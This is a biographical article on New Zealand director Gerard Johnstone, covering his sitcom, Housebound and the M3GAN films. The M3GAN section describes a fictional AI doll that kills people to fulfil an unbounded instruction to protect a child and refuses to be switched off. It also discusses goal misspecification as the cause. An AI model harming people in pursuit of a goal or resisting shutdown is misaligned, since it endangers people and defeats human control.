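# Gerard Johnstone: from New Zealand television and Housebound to the M3GAN films

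## Early work and New Zealand television

Gerard Johnstone is a New Zealand writer and director best known for horror comedy. His four main works are the sitcom *The Jaquie Brown Diaries* (2008–2009), his first feature *Housebound* (2014), and two films about a robot doll built as a child's companion, *M3GAN* (2022) and *M3GAN 2.0* (2025). Two American companies, Blumhouse and Atomic Monster, made the M3GAN films together. Jason Blum founded Blumhouse, which specialises in low-budget horror, and Atomic Monster belongs to the director and producer James Wan. Johnstone's part in the writing differs from film to film. He explained in Film Stories' *M3gan interview* that Wan and the screenwriter Akela Cooper devised the story for *M3GAN*, and Cooper wrote the screenplay. On the sequel, he and Cooper share the story credit.

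### From Invercargill to 48Hours

Johnstone grew up in Invercargill, a small city near the bottom of the South Island, where by his account boys who were not playing rugby were probably indoors watching television. He liked kung fu films but never owned a camera. His English teacher at Verdon College, Sue Crawford, told the local paper that he and a friend made a short clip for a class module on film, and that at 16 he was "extremely focused and serious about film-making". Johnstone did not think a film career was likely. According to the Otago Daily Times article *From meat works to making waves in Hollywood*, he spent eight months in an Australian meat works, then began a course at the Australian Stunt Academy in 1998. He also had a job making ovens in Christchurch. These jobs made him want work that would not feel like work, and he enrolled at South Seas, a film school in Auckland, where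 he took up writing first and then film more generally.

In the early 2000s he worked at C4, a music television channel. There he met Jaquie Brown, an English-born presenter who had come to television from student radio.

Johnstone's first finished film came out of a contest. The producer Ant Timpson had seen the 48 Hour Film Project, an American competition that began in Washington in 2001, and brought it to Auckland in 2003 as part of a festival he ran. According to Timpson's history of the event in NZ On Screen (2022), teams have from 7pm on Friday to 7pm on Sunday to write, shoot and edit a short film and complete its soundtrack. They learn their genre only at the start and must include a few compulsory elements, such as a prop, a character or a line of dialogue, which makes it harder to turn up with a film already written. Timpson expected about four teams in the first year and got 44.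 Johnstone won, and the other entrants included Brown and Taika Waititi, who took part as an actor.

According to NZ On Screen's *Special Crimes Unit*, entries that year had to include a rock 'n' roll legend named Gnarly Watson, a torch, and the line "I didn't see that coming". Johnstone's team made a spoof police thriller, also called *Special Crimes Unit*, in which two incompetent detectives, Rosco and Spasgetty, investigate the death of a groupie. Their chief suspects Watson because there is a lot of cocaine around and Watson missed one of his own concerts. The film came second in the international final in Austin, Texas. Later New Zealand winners could not compete in that final, because Timpson broke with the American organisers in 2004 and started an independent contest, 48Hours.

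Johnstone also won in 2005, with *A Fairly Good Tale*, which he directed with Luke Sharpe. NZ On Screen compares this fairy-tale adventure, in which Johnstone plays the villain, to *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*. Both shorts take a familiar genre and make fools the main characters. This is partly because of the contest, which assigns each team a genre and gives them two days to make a film. Timpson complains that in some years nearly every entry was a comedy. But Johnstone kept working this way when no one assigned him a genre, and with many of the same people. Ryan Lampp, who played Spasgetty, became a regular in the sitcom, and Sharpe produced *Housebound* and *Terry Teo*.

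Johnstone doubts he would have made a film without the 48Hours competition. In 1News' *M3GAN director Gerard Johnstone on sequels, shooting in New Zealand* (2023), he described film-making in New Zealand as a part-time job for most people who do it, and credited 48Hours with getting a whole generation off the couch. He put some of his prize money into a comedy pilot, a trial episode made to persuade a broadcaster to order a series. The project "went nowhere", according to NZ On Screen's *Gerard Johnstone*, but it was not quite wasted. People at the network had seen and liked *Special Crimes Unit*, and TV3, a commercial channel, had already turned down one of his pilots when he came back with Brown.

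### The Jaquie Brown Diaries

By 2007 Brown had left C4 and was the light-relief reporter on *Campbell Live*, TV3's nightly current affairs programme, where her assignments included sitting in a bath full of chips. She felt out of place among serious journalists. Over drinks one evening that March, she told Johnstone and the producer Hayley Cunningham about her week, and the three came up with a sitcom in which she would play herself. Johnstone told the NZ Herald in 2008 that his models were *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, in which the American comedy writer Larry David plays a more disagreeable version of himself, and *Frontline*, an Australian satire of current affairs television. Brown pitched the idea to TV3 by email. Kelly Martin, the channel's director of programming, liked the pairing even though none of the three had made a television comedy.

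The Jaquie Brown of the series is a minor celebrity who reports quirky stories for a programme called *McHuntly at 7* and will do nearly anything to become more famous. "She's an idiot," said Johnstone, who also called the character insecure and overambitious. In the first episode, the producers hire a second quirky reporter, Serita Singh (Madeleine Sami), hoping to attract ethnic minority viewers. Jaquie assures her diary that she is not racist and is if anything jealous, since being Fijian "makes everyone feel sorry for her". She then talks her way into Serita's interview with a visiting rapper and ruins it. The diary serves as the show's voice-over, which parodies narrated American series such as *Sex and the City*, and many of the jokes depend on the difference between what Jaquie writes and what she has just done.

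Much of the material was true. A gynaecologist had recognised Brown from television during an examination, and the series opens with that scene. Strangers mistook her for the singer Jackie Clarke, so Clarke appears as herself and the two fight with cocktail food. Other public figures agreed to appear, including Helen Clark, then prime minister. Because *McHuntly at 7* looked so much like *Campbell Live*, Brown invited John Campbell and his producer Carol Hirschfeld round for wine and cheese to warn them, and Campbell took it well.

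NZ On Air, the public agency that funds local broadcasting, paid about NZ$645,000 of the NZ$660,000 budget for six half-hour episodes. That comes to NZ$110,000 an episode, close to the NZ$100,000 that Johnstone remembers. The agency's money came from a fund for new ideas, and the three founders put in their own savings through their company, Young, Gifted & Brown. Johnstone calls the show very cheap, and it was for a scripted sitcom with a full cast, though some New Zealand comedy was made for much less. In December 2008 the same agency gave the late-night series *Moon TV* less than NZ$29,000 an episode. A guest appearance by the American rapper Vanilla Ice suffered because of the small budget. A crew in Florida filmed it against a green screen, and the footage came back slightly out of focus.

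Johnstone wrote the scripts with Jodie Molloy, a playwright and former publicist, and directed every episode. He has said that they filmed at weekends, but the Herald's feature, published days before the first broadcast, describes six weeks of continuous shooting that ended in January 2008. Brown recalled getting shingles from the stress of those weeks. The Herald's earlier account is the safer one for the main shoot. The weekend filming may have been for extra scenes, since the crew was still shooting additional material less than a month before the show aired.

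Johnstone's method was simple. He told Film Stories that he would film a scene once in a wide shot of everybody, known as the master, and then twice more over the shoulders of the two people talking, each favouring one face. An editor can put together almost any conversation from those three shots, cutting to whoever is speaking or reacting and returning to the master when somebody moves. The method saves time on lighting and planning, and leaves the timing of jokes to the edit. Johnstone found it easy, but he discovered on *Housebound* that it had taught him little about using a camera to build suspense.

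Shooting days were long even though the coverage was easy. The Herald's reporter watched Johnstone film a single scene, which took five hours, in an editing suite in the Auckland suburb of Epsom, with the air conditioning off because of the noise. Brown and the comedian Mike Loder, who plays a grumpy tape editor, repeated one 30-second exchange with small changes of wording and timing, while Johnstone kept asking for one more. Brown had no professional acting experience and hadn't known where to stand on the first day of the shoot.

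NZ On Air's *New TV Comedies For The New Year* (2008) lists a grant of NZ$1,296,441 for the second series, which ran for eight episodes between October and December 2009. That was about NZ$162,000 an episode, 50% more than for the first series. Jaquie has lost her job for trying to get Serita sacked, and is endorsing a carpet warehouse to pay the rent. Serita has a hit single and a sitcom that everyone in the story thinks is brilliant. In the Otago Daily Times article *Grim days ahead for Jaquie Brown*, Johnstone described that sitcom as "cheap, unoriginal", a joke at the expense of his own show.

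This series brought back the genre parody of the short films at full length. In the two-part story "Brown's Bush", Jaquie is stuck co-hosting a radio programme with a man she loathes, so she accepts a late vacancy on *Celebrity Frontiers*, a reality contest like *Survivor* whose players must live as early settlers did. She assumes that contestants on such programmes exaggerate their misery for the cameras, but finds that they don't and wants to go home. Her publicist, Kim Sharee, points out that an early exit would finish her career, so she can leave only by winning. Up to this point the parody follows the reality format closely, and the elimination rule drives the plot. In the second part, Jaquie gets the celebrities lost in the bush, and they blunder into a training camp of Māori militants, who take them hostage. The contest becomes a kidnap thriller, covered by the national news. Jaquie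 rescues the others and comes out more famous than ever. Each change of genre raises the danger, but Jaquie wants the same thing throughout, so the story remains about a vain reporter even when it is far from a newsroom.

Sowman-Lund (2021), in *Why The Jaquie Brown Diaries needs another season*, lists this drift from light media satire to terrorists among the show's pleasures and calls it the best comedy New Zealand has made. He writes openly as a fan who was 11 when it first aired. Reviews at the time were mostly warm. The NZ Herald critic thought the first episode "simply rather good" and Brown a gifted comic, but complained that most of the supporting cast, except Loder, signalled the jokes as if there were a laugh track. *The Listener* called it "a local sitcom that doesn't suck". Both series won the comedy prize at the Qantas Film and Television Awards, in 2009 and 2010. In the second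 year Johnstone also won best director for a drama or comedy programme, according to Scoop's *Winners 2010 Qantas Film And Television Awards*.

Logo, an American cable channel owned by MTV and aimed at gay and lesbian viewers, began showing the six-episode first series on 12 June 2010. The channel reached 37 million homes, according to the trade site ScreenHub. Johnstone noticed how strongly gay audiences took to Jaquie, and put it down to a fondness for "fierce but flawed female characters". Years later, at a test screening of *M3GAN*, he wondered whether the same thing might happen.

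The last episode ends on a cliffhanger, with Jaquie and Serita agreeing to fight it out on a talent show and the words "To be continued" on the screen, but no more episodes followed. Brown said in a later interview (Sowman-Lund, 2021, *Jaquie Brown*) that she could not remember exactly why. She suspected money was the reason, and thought that she and Johnstone had offered a one-off special when the network wanted a whole third series. Johnstone got as far as an outline, which he believes was titled "The Brown Ultimatum".

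### Terry Teo and The New Legends of Monkey

After *Housebound*, Johnstone went back to television with Sharpe. *Terry Teo* (2016) revives the skateboarding boy hero of *Terry and the Gunrunners*, a 1982 graphic novel by Bob Kerr and Stephen Ballantyne that became a television series in 1985. In *Throwback Thursday*, Johnstone (2016) writes that Terry was "our first real comic book hero" to New Zealand children of the time, a working-class boy of vaguely Polynesian descent whose family ate chops and worried about money. Johnstone remembered the 1985 series as the greatest thing New Zealand television had ever produced. When he watched it again after he and Sharpe bought the rights, he found it about as sophisticated as a Christmas pantomime, with a Terry who mostly squinted and said "gee-whiz". He still admired the makers' nerve in filming all over the North Island and giving a former prime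 minister, Robert Muldoon, a part that the story did not need.

So he kept the character and the adventure but changed the tone. He described his version as Elmore Leonard for children, after the American crime novelist, with a little of Shane Black, who wrote *Lethal Weapon*. The tone led to a dispute with the state-owned network TVNZ. The episodes were rated PG (parental guidance), and TVNZ wanted them cut to a G (suitable for everyone) so that they could run in a children's slot. The producers disagreed. RNZ's *Nights' Culture* (2016) reported that TVNZ then released the series on its on-demand website first, and all the episodes were online by late August. TVNZ2 did not broadcast it until the end of November, at 7pm on a Sunday.

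Despite the argument over the show's suitability for children, Sills (2016) held it up as a model for family programming in *More Terry Teo, less Filthy Rich*, and it won Best Children's Programme at the New Zealand Television Awards in 2017. Few people outside the country saw it. Johnstone and Sharpe never found a distributor abroad, which Johnstone blames partly on their being a team of two with nobody to handle sales.

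Netflix carried *The New Legends of Monkey* (2018) internationally. The series is a fantasy adventure for younger viewers that draws on the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, with episodes of about 23 minutes. Johnstone directed six of the first season's ten episodes: the first four, then two more as he alternated with another director. The critic Martin, in *Now Streaming*, enjoyed his "light touch" and noted that the fights are short and nearly bloodless. The job suited Johnstone, who had grown up on kung fu films and trained at a stunt academy. It was also the first series he directed without writing any of it.

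## Housebound and the offers that followed

Johnstone wrote, directed and edited *Housebound*, his first feature, over about four years. In the film, a young woman is sentenced to house arrest with her mother in a house that may be haunted. Johnstone saw this as a comic idea, and in The Austin Chronicle's *SXSW Gets Housebound* he traced it to catching *Ghosthunters* on television and being amused by people who diagnose a haunting as though they were fixing a dishwasher. In RNZ's *Housebound plays to the home crowd*, he said he wanted to put characters from a kitchen-sink drama, a realistic story about ordinary people at home, into a ghost mystery. The single setting also kept costs down. In Darren's World of Entertainment's *Housebound director tackles the Q&A* (2014), he explained that he needed a film he could make for $250,000, so the title was more or less inevitable.

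### The budget

That sum, in New Zealand dollars, was the maximum under Escalator, a scheme through which the New Zealand Film Commission, the state film agency, funded low-budget features that it wanted made quickly. Johnstone and his producer, Luke Sharpe, described the experience in a 2014 talk, which was written up by Script to Screen, a New Zealand organisation for screenwriters. Applicants submitted three one-page ideas each, and Johnstone said the selectors liked *Housebound* least of his. The Commission put the 12 shortlisted teams up at a smart hotel with buffet lunches, but the winning teams later stayed somewhere with rats. Johnstone then had two months to turn one page into a script of about 100, and he thinks the scheme should have asked for scripts from the start.

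The money did not cover the whole film. Johnstone put the final cost at NZ$350,000 in cash, which is the best figure available, and about NZ$1.5 million "in kind", meaning work and goods that people supplied for little or nothing. Some accounts give the budget as US$400,000, which looks too high, since NZ$350,000 was worth around US$300,000 or a little less at the time. Flicks' *Director Gerard Johnstone on Upcoming ‘Housebound’ US Remake* includes the film-makers' press release, which gives NZ$250,000, but that leaves out the money Sharpe raised later.

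Cast and crew made up much of the difference. Escalator reserved half of a film's proceeds for them, at percentages fixed in advance, but a crew member who had worked on *Housebound* argued in the Screen Industry Guild's *Dramas on Low Budgets* (2014) that this would often be symbolic, because low-budget New Zealand films seldom make much profit. Sharpe told people to take any better offer that came along. The production designer searched rubbish bins for materials. One of the finished sets impressed Johnstone so much that he went home and rewrote the scene to match its quality.

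### A ghost story that changes into something else

Kylie Bucknell (Morgana O'Reilly) attacks a cash machine with a sledgehammer and explosives, then strands her getaway car on a speed bump. A judge confines her for eight months to the home of her mother, Miriam (Rima Te Wiata), who rarely stops talking, and her stepfather, Graeme. Kylie's ankle monitor raises the alarm if she leaves the property. Miriam believes the house is haunted and rings radio programmes to discuss it. Kylie mocks her until a hand grabs Kylie in the basement.

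The next scene shows how Johnstone combines frights and jokes. Kylie decides that there is an intruder, hears someone upstairs and attacks him. He is Amos (Glen-Paul Waru), the security contractor responsible for her monitor, who has come because it registered a breach. The false scare, in which tension ends with a harmless explanation, is a standard device, but here the explanation depends on a plot rule the audience already knows. Amos is also an amateur ghost hunter, and although he seems to be the sensible outsider, he is the keenest believer in the house. He takes Miriam's side and promises to return with equipment, whereas the official in most haunted-house films would tell the frightened woman to calm down. The scene is funny and gives Kylie a partner for the investigation, but leaves the hand unexplained.

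Kylie and Amos learn that the house used to be a halfway house and the site of a murder. They find part of a denture, and because the neighbour wears dentures, Kylie breaks into his house to steal them. The neighbour is innocent, and there is no ghost. Eugene, a gifted young electrician whom the neighbour once took in, has been living inside the Bucknells' walls and causing the disturbances. Ryan Lampp, one of the two detectives in *Special Crimes Unit*, plays him. The killer is Dennis, the psychologist who has been telling Kylie that she is deluded. Cinesthesiac's *Housebound* (2015) describes the film as a ghost story that becomes a thriller about an intruder hiding in a house, and then a murder mystery. The family comedy continues throughout, because Kylie can't investigate anything without dealing with Miriam. In ScreenAnarchy's *Five Questions For HOUSEBOUND Director Gerard Johnstone*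 (2014), Johnstone said that the film was about the disconnect within families, and that a good ghost mystery might be all they need to bring them together.

Johnstone knew the ending and the main twists before he started writing, but not how to set them up. Every noise in the walls has to make sense first as a ghost's and later as Eugene's, without the audience guessing the second explanation too early. NZ On Screen quotes him calling such a plot "paralyzingly difficult" to write. The single location made it harder, since a detective who can't go out meets few suspects and finds few clues. He told CHUD, an American film site, that the story gained momentum only when he let Kylie get as far as the neighbour's house. This gave him a suspect, a burglary and somebody who could tell her about Eugene.

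Johnstone had come from making 22-minute sitcom episodes and knew no thriller writers who could help him. He spent months getting up at midday, with Post-it notes covering his walls. He had hoped that nobody had used the twist of a person in the walls before, but *The Pact*, an American horror film with a similar idea, came out while he was editing his first block of footage. By 2014 he knew of three such films. He took this calmly, reasoning that anyone who takes three years to finish a film should expect somebody else to use the same idea first.

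### Shooting it twice

Johnstone considered the script structurally flawed, but filming began in late 2011 because waiting longer might have lost them the Commission's money. The first shoot lasted about four weeks and produced half a film, little of which he liked. Kylie did little except make witty remarks, the script led the actors to play everything too broadly, and he noticed that the crew were laughing because they felt they should. "This movie has no soul," he remembered thinking. Sharpe complained that things kept happening to Kylie while she did nothing about them.

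While Sharpe looked for more money, Johnstone wrote another draft. He cut a lot of the dialogue and shot what he called "an entirely new middle bit". The most important change was to Kylie. He had made her tough on purpose, so that it would mean something when she got scared, but in the early footage she showed only contempt for the haunting, which gave the audience no reason to worry. In the new material O'Reilly moved through the house more warily, and the jokes came with some sense of danger.

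In the Motion Picture Association's 2025 interview *“M3GAN 2.0” Writer/Director Gerard Johnstone on Killer Tech, Callbacks, and Respecting Genre*, Johnstone said the comedy in *Housebound* had been there from the start but fell flat without the horror, because nothing seemed to be at stake. He still draws the same lesson from the film, that a director who mixes genres has to treat both with respect. In /Film's *M3GAN Director Gerard Johnstone On How To Balance Comedy With Creepiness*, he credits the British zombie comedy *Shaun of the Dead* with showing him how seriously a film could take both genres. He also believes that anyone can learn to create tension but nobody can learn to be funnier, so he worked on the tension.

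Much of what he had to learn was about the camera. Suspense needs more planning than the three-shot coverage of his sitcom, because the frame determines how much the audience knows. A close shot of a frightened face hides whatever the character is looking at, while a wider one may show viewers an open door that she hasn't noticed. Johnstone told Film Stories that he learned "the hard way" how directly the camera's position affects what people think and feel. Between shoots he watched every decent horror film he could find, mostly with the sound off, and studied the images first, then the music, then the sound design. A recent film of *Jane Eyre* also impressed him because it relied so much on pictures, whereas he said his television work had been more like radio.

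Rewriting also improved the comedy. A dinner-table scene was predictably awkward until Johnstone made Miriam casually racist. The laughs now come from what a kindly woman says without thinking, with no need for a clever reply. He liked the scene even more because the rest of the film ignores national and cultural identity, a favourite subject of New Zealand cinema. He expected the scene to get him into trouble at some point.

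The house made the extra filming difficult. Three good locations had already fallen through over money or insurance. The owners of the fourth spent the location fee on renovations they had wanted for ten years, so the building no longer matched the earlier footage. For the basement, Johnstone had found a stone-walled cellar under a house whose owner hoarded junk and insisted the place really was haunted. The owner pulled out at the last minute, Johnstone recalled in Flicks' *Gerard Johnstone, director of ‘Housebound’*, so the basement became a side garage in the script. They ran out of time to shoot the garage scenes, which turned out to be lucky because the man sold his house, Sharpe tracked down the buyer, and they got the cellar after all.

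### Release and reception

Sharpe sent a rough cut to South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas. When the organisers asked for a newer version, the pair cancelled Christmas to finish one. *Housebound* had its world premiere there on 10 March 2014. Some accounts give the 11th, the day of the second screening, but Whittaker wrote in an Austin Chronicle interview published that day that the premiere had taken place "last night". Johnstone thought the festival had gone only fairly well until he read the reviews. He preferred the New Zealand premiere in July, where 1,800 people laughed and screamed in Auckland's Civic Theatre. The film opened in New Zealand cinemas on 4 September. XLrator Media released it in the United States on 17 October, in a few cinemas and on demand.

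Rotten Tomatoes counts 95% of the 43 reviews it collected for Housebound as positive. Variety's critic called the film a "near-flawless mix of laughs and scares" and praised Johnstone for never letting the silliness spoil the frightening parts, a problem he had gone back to fix. Chuck Bowen of Slant thought the separate elements were well handled but didn't form a coherent whole. The film has so many twists that characters have to explain a good deal of the plot in speeches near the end.

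*Housebound* reminded many reviewers of Peter Jackson, who made bloody horror comedies in New Zealand before *The Lord of the Rings*. Time Out's review compared the crumbling house, with its flock wallpaper and Big Ben doorbell, to the one in *Braindead* (1992). NZ On Screen's page on the film quotes Jackson calling it "Bloody brilliant". Jackson sponsored the 48Hours contest, whose founder, Ant Timpson, was an executive producer on *Housebound* and brought the film to his attention. By coincidence, *Housebound* had been Jackson's original title for *Braindead*.

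At the 2014 Moas, New Zealand's film awards, *Housebound* lost in ten categories, including best film, best director and acting categories for O'Reilly and Te Wiata. Its only win was for its poster, according to NZ On Screen. It did better at specialist festivals, winning best feature in Neuchâtel, Switzerland, and both best horror film and best comedy at Toronto After Dark.

The film-makers' press release says *Housebound* was "only modestly successful at home" in ticket sales, but also that it topped on-demand charts in North America. The first statement is easier to trust, since film-makers have no reason to play down a success in their own publicity.

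### Offers from Hollywood

Johnstone acquired an American agent, who mostly sent him horror scripts. He had made a horror film only because his funny idea required one, but the industry now saw him as a horror director. He agreed to make some films in other genres, but none were made. *Housebound* also brought him to the attention of James Wan, which eventually led to his second feature, *M3GAN*, released in the United States nearly nine years after *Housebound* premiered. Johnstone worked in television for part of that time, and has also said that writing is hard to combine with raising young children.

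Hollywood's first plan for *Housebound* was a remake. In February 2015 New Line Cinema, the studio behind *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, bought the remake rights after Jackson helped bring the film to its attention. Flickering Myth (2015) questioned the need for an English-language remake of a film that was less than a year old and already in English. A New Line executive had praised Johnstone for managing the difficult mix of scares and comedy, but the studio wanted another director, with Johnstone and Sharpe as executive producers. When asked how satisfying a remake would be if the original was ten out of ten, Johnstone said eight. He envied the new filmmakers for being able to build their own house, which nobody would throw them out of after four weeks.

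In 2016 New Line hired Chris Borrelli, the writer of *The Vatican Tapes*, to script the remake, according to Bloody Disgusting's *New Line Pulls ‘Housebound’ Writer Out of the Walls*. No further announcements followed, and no remake has appeared.

A much larger project came up in August 2017. Warner Bros. had been trying for years to film *Justice League Dark*, a DC comic in which the magician John Constantine, the plant creature Swamp Thing and other supernatural characters fight threats that the ordinary Justice League can't handle. Guillermo del Toro had planned to direct it but left. Johnstone pitched himself as director, and the studio turned him down but liked his ideas enough to hire him to revise the script, according to ScreenCrush's *‘Justice League Dark’ Brings in Another New Writer*. Reports differ on whether this was a full rewrite or a lighter polish. The studio did not make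 the film, and by January 2023 the project was on hold, according to Sowman-Lund (2023), *The New Zealander responsible for M3GAN, the buzziest film in the world*.

The film Johnstone most wanted to make was a sports film about Sonia Manaena, who managed a department store in Invercargill, his home town. She had gone to a gym to lose weight, but after a year she switched to powerlifting, prompted by photographs of powerlifters on her coach's wall. At 51 she came second at the world championships in Sweden, then received the gold medal when the Russian winner failed a drug test. The Otago Daily Times' *Powerlifting* describes about 250 friends, relatives and supporters gathering at Invercargill's Civic Theatre to see her get it. Johnstone was already talking in 2014 about a sports film set in the town, which he said would be the first to get the accent right. He approached Manaena in 2015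 and planned to shoot the following year. In January 2023 the project was still "cooking in the background" because *M3GAN* had taken up his time and he wanted to wait until he could get her story right.

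## M3GAN: how Johnstone was hired and what he contributed

*M3GAN* was the first feature Johnstone directed from somebody else's script. It began at James Wan's company, Atomic Monster, with a conversation about the shortage of killer-doll films. People assumed Wan made them, but he pointed out that none of his dolls had killed anyone. They were only conduits for a demon or, in *Saw*, a mouthpiece for a murderer. According to The Writing Studio's *M3GAN*, the group then came up with "Annabelle meets The Terminator". Annabelle is the haunted doll of Wan's *Conjuring* films, and the new doll would go wrong for technological rather than supernatural reasons.

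Akela Cooper, then a television writer on *Luke Cage*, got the job of turning this into a script. In the Los Angeles Times' *The writer behind ‘M3GAN’ on its bonkers horror* (2023), she said the doll's name came to her first and the words behind the acronym later. The human story came from her sister, who once told Cooper that she would get the children if anything happened to their parents. Cooper was alarmed, and gave the same problem to Gemma, a career woman who has to take in her orphaned niece and leaves the doll to look after her. Wan asked for the killings to result from Gemma's own instruction to the doll, which makes her guilt worse. Warner Bros. turned the project down because it already had Annabelle, so Wan took it to Jason Blum.

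### The instruction to protect Cady

Gemma (Allison Williams) designs toys for a company in Seattle and is secretly using its money to build M3GAN (Model 3 Generative Android), a child-sized doll that learns from what it sees and hears. After her sister dies in a car crash, Gemma becomes the guardian of eight-year-old Cady (Violet McGraw) and doesn't know how to comfort her. She finishes the prototype and pairs it with Cady. This gives Cady a companion and lets the company test the product. M3GAN's instruction is to "protect Cady from harm, both physical and emotional" (West, 2023, *M3GAN director talks designing a new horror icon*).

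M3GAN's instructions give it a goal but set no limit on how to reach it, and they place no value on anybody except Cady. The word "emotional" makes this worse, since anyone who upsets her could count as a threat. M3GAN first kills the neighbour's dog, which has attacked Cady. It then tears the ear off a boy who is bullying her and chases him into the path of a car. Next it kills the neighbour, who has been harassing Gemma and Cady about the missing dog. The doll's response stays the same even though the danger to Cady is smaller each time. M3GAN is also good at the ordinary part of its job, and Cady becomes so attached to it that she slaps Gemma when she is separated from the doll.

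Robotics Through Science Fiction's *M3GAN* (2023) argues that a robot could really learn to behave like this, because real robots do learn unintended behaviour and the hardest part of machine learning is specifying what they should do. This explains the early deaths well, but it is less convincing when M3GAN kills Gemma's boss David and his assistant on the way out of the laboratory, since neither is threatening Cady. Their deaths could still follow from the instruction to protect Cady, because M3GAN can't protect her while switched off. But the film also shows the doll short-circuiting after the dog attack and becoming more independent, so there is no single clear cause.

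Johnstone told West that M3GAN was like a walking, talking iPhone that replies that it isn't ready when its owner wants to turn it off. He also called the doll a bit like an AI Antichrist, with *The Omen* in mind. He came to see M3GAN as neither good nor evil later, while preparing the sequel.

### Why the producers wanted him

Wan and Blum both chose Johnstone because of *Housebound*. In *Housebound Made James Wan Realize Gerard Johnstone Was Perfect For M3GAN*, Tinnin quotes Wan praising how the film could be creepy one moment and goofy the next. Blum wanted someone who could handle the set pieces but had "a cheeky approach", according to JoBlo's *Blumhouse & James Wan team for killer doll flick M3gan*, which mistakenly calls Johnstone Australian. Blum thought the idea of a robot friend turning killer already had dark humour, and that the film would fail under a director who ignored this.

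Johnstone did not have to pitch for the job. Blumhouse had sent him other scripts, and since *Housebound* he had turned away from several straight horror films because they were too bleak. In Rue Morgue's *Exclusive Interview*, he said that *M3GAN* appealed to him because it wasn't a straight horror story. In Hot Press' *M3GAN 2.0 director Gerard Johnstone* (2025), he called the same script "more of a straight horror film". The Rue Morgue account is more reliable, since he gave it more than two years earlier and it agrees with Blum's view that the idea was already darkly funny.

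Johnstone also gave inconsistent dates, telling Hot Press that he first got the script in 2019 but that he had been on the project since 2018. The 2018 date is right. Pearson (2018), in *James Wan and Jason Blum Reunite for Killer Doll Movie ‘M3GAN’*, reported on 19 July 2018 that a director was already attached, and Empire's *James Wan Producing New Doll Horror M3GAN For Blumhouse* identified the director as Johnstone. The 2019 script may have been a later draft, since development stopped and restarted around then.

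### Cooper's script and Johnstone's changes

The 2018 script, as Empire describes it, already had the roboticist, the orphaned niece and the doll whose programming works too well. Johnstone told Film Stories that Cooper gave him the basic structure and that many of the set pieces are exactly as she wrote them, although much else changed over the years along with the locations and actors.

Cooper and Johnstone both shaped the film's parenting allegory. Cooper wanted to show that people can't hand the care of a child to technology, and gave Cady a therapist who warns Gemma about the bond with the doll. Johnstone said in *The New Zealander responsible for M3GAN* (Sowman-Lund, 2023) that the allegory was clear when he first read the script. He added satire about phones and tablets, and told /Film that he put his own failings as a parent "front and center" as a way of admitting to them.

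Johnstone's complaint was about adults as much as children. He said the first thing children see when they run into their parents' bedroom is two people on their phones. He admitted that a screen is useful while someone is cooking dinner, but he doubted that hours of it could be good for a child, and there was little research on the question. He blamed technology companies that "move fast and break things" and discover the damage afterwards. M3GAN takes this to an extreme by offering to do all the tedious parts of parenting. Johnstone said parents who hand a child over to such a machine may not get the child back.

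Johnstone was proudest of how the film deals with grief. Parents want a sad child to stop being sad, and Gemma uses M3GAN to make that happen as fast as she can. This distracts Cady from her parents' deaths but does not help her get over them. Gemma eventually tells Cady this, which is the closest the film comes to stating its argument outright.

Johnstone knew little about artificial intelligence and isn't on social media, which Wan considered an advantage. He read magazine articles on AI and psychology, and Alex Kauffmann of Google was among the people who commented on the script. They gave him a better idea of how such machines work and some of the vocabulary for Gemma's laboratory scenes.

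He also chose the song "Titanium". He wanted M3GAN to sing at a piano, so he listened to people playing pop songs on toy pianos and found a version of "Titanium" on YouTube. He recalled in /Film's *M3GAN Director Gerard Johnstone On A.I., The Future Of The Series* that it sounded like M3GAN's anthem and that he never considered another song.

### Child's Play and the move to Auckland

A remake of *Child's Play*, the 1988 film about a murderous doll named Chucky, caused the first delay. The remake was due in 2019 and also made fun of the technology industry, so the producers of *M3GAN* waited to see how it did before they resumed development.

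The remake also affected the design. Johnstone told West that M3GAN was much shorter in the original script and that they made it taller to get as far from Chucky as possible. He also liked the idea of the doll walking beside Cady at the same height. Cooper remembers the height as part of her plan, because the doll had to match whatever child it befriended. Cady was six or seven in Cooper's early version and eight in the film. Both accounts may be partly true, since an older Cady needed a taller doll and Cooper also wanted to avoid comparisons with Chucky.

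The production planned to shoot in Montreal but moved to New Zealand because Covid was surging in Montreal and New Zealand had almost none. Johnstone was sorry to lose Montreal, which he thought more cinematic, and it was hard to find places around Auckland that could pass for America. The toy company's lobby is at the Auckland University of Technology, and Gemma's house is in the suburb of Sunnyhills. The New Zealand Film Commission counts 245 New Zealanders in the crew and 15 in the cast. Wan and Blum stayed away from the set and left Johnstone largely alone. During preparation, he assumed the film would go to a streaming service, and he learned only a couple of weeks before the shoot that Universal had bigger plans for it.

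Shooting ran from June to mid-August 2021, just before New Zealand went into lockdown, and the ending changed during the shoot. Johnstone had wanted M3GAN to throw the head of Bruce, an older robot of Gemma's, down a corridor. M3GAN's severed torso would then come through the smoke attached to Bruce's body. The crew tried to film this, but "the physics didn't work out", he said in GamesRadar+'s *M3GAN director explains why the movie's original ending was changed*. In the finished film, Cady uses Bruce to tear M3GAN in half and then stabs the processor in M3GAN's head with a screwdriver. Johnstone came to prefer this ending because it made Cady more interesting. It also makes her choose between her aunt and the doll, and Johnstone said that for a long time nobody working on the film was sure which she would pick.

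### Building and performing the doll

Johnstone wanted M3GAN to look "almost real". Adrien Morot and Kathy Tse, who make lifelike prosthetics in Montreal, had shown him human figures that he couldn't tell from people, which convinced him to go far into the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a figure that looks nearly human. Wan supported him but reminded him that creepy dolls are creepy partly because they still look like dolls, according to Den of Geek's *How a Late-Night Idea Made M3GAN a Viral Hit*. They settled on a look in between.

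The character changed from a brunette in a slightly Tim Burton style to an icy blonde. Johnstone based her clothes on those of 1950s screen stars such as Audrey Hepburn, because he thought a beautiful villain would be more disturbing than an ugly one. The final dress was close to the second picture in his reference book, with striped sleeves and a ribbon added. It was simple enough for people to copy at home, which he hadn't planned.

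The film used several versions of M3GAN, depending mostly on the size of the shot. Morot told Creative First that close-ups and medium shots show a remote-controlled animatronic puppet. In wider shots, or when M3GAN runs, fights or dances, Amie Donald, a New Zealand competitive dancer, plays her in a silicone mask. The mask couldn't move like a face, so effects artists animated it afterwards. The film also used posable and stunt dolls. Johnstone estimated that a fully computer-generated M3GAN would have quadrupled the budget.

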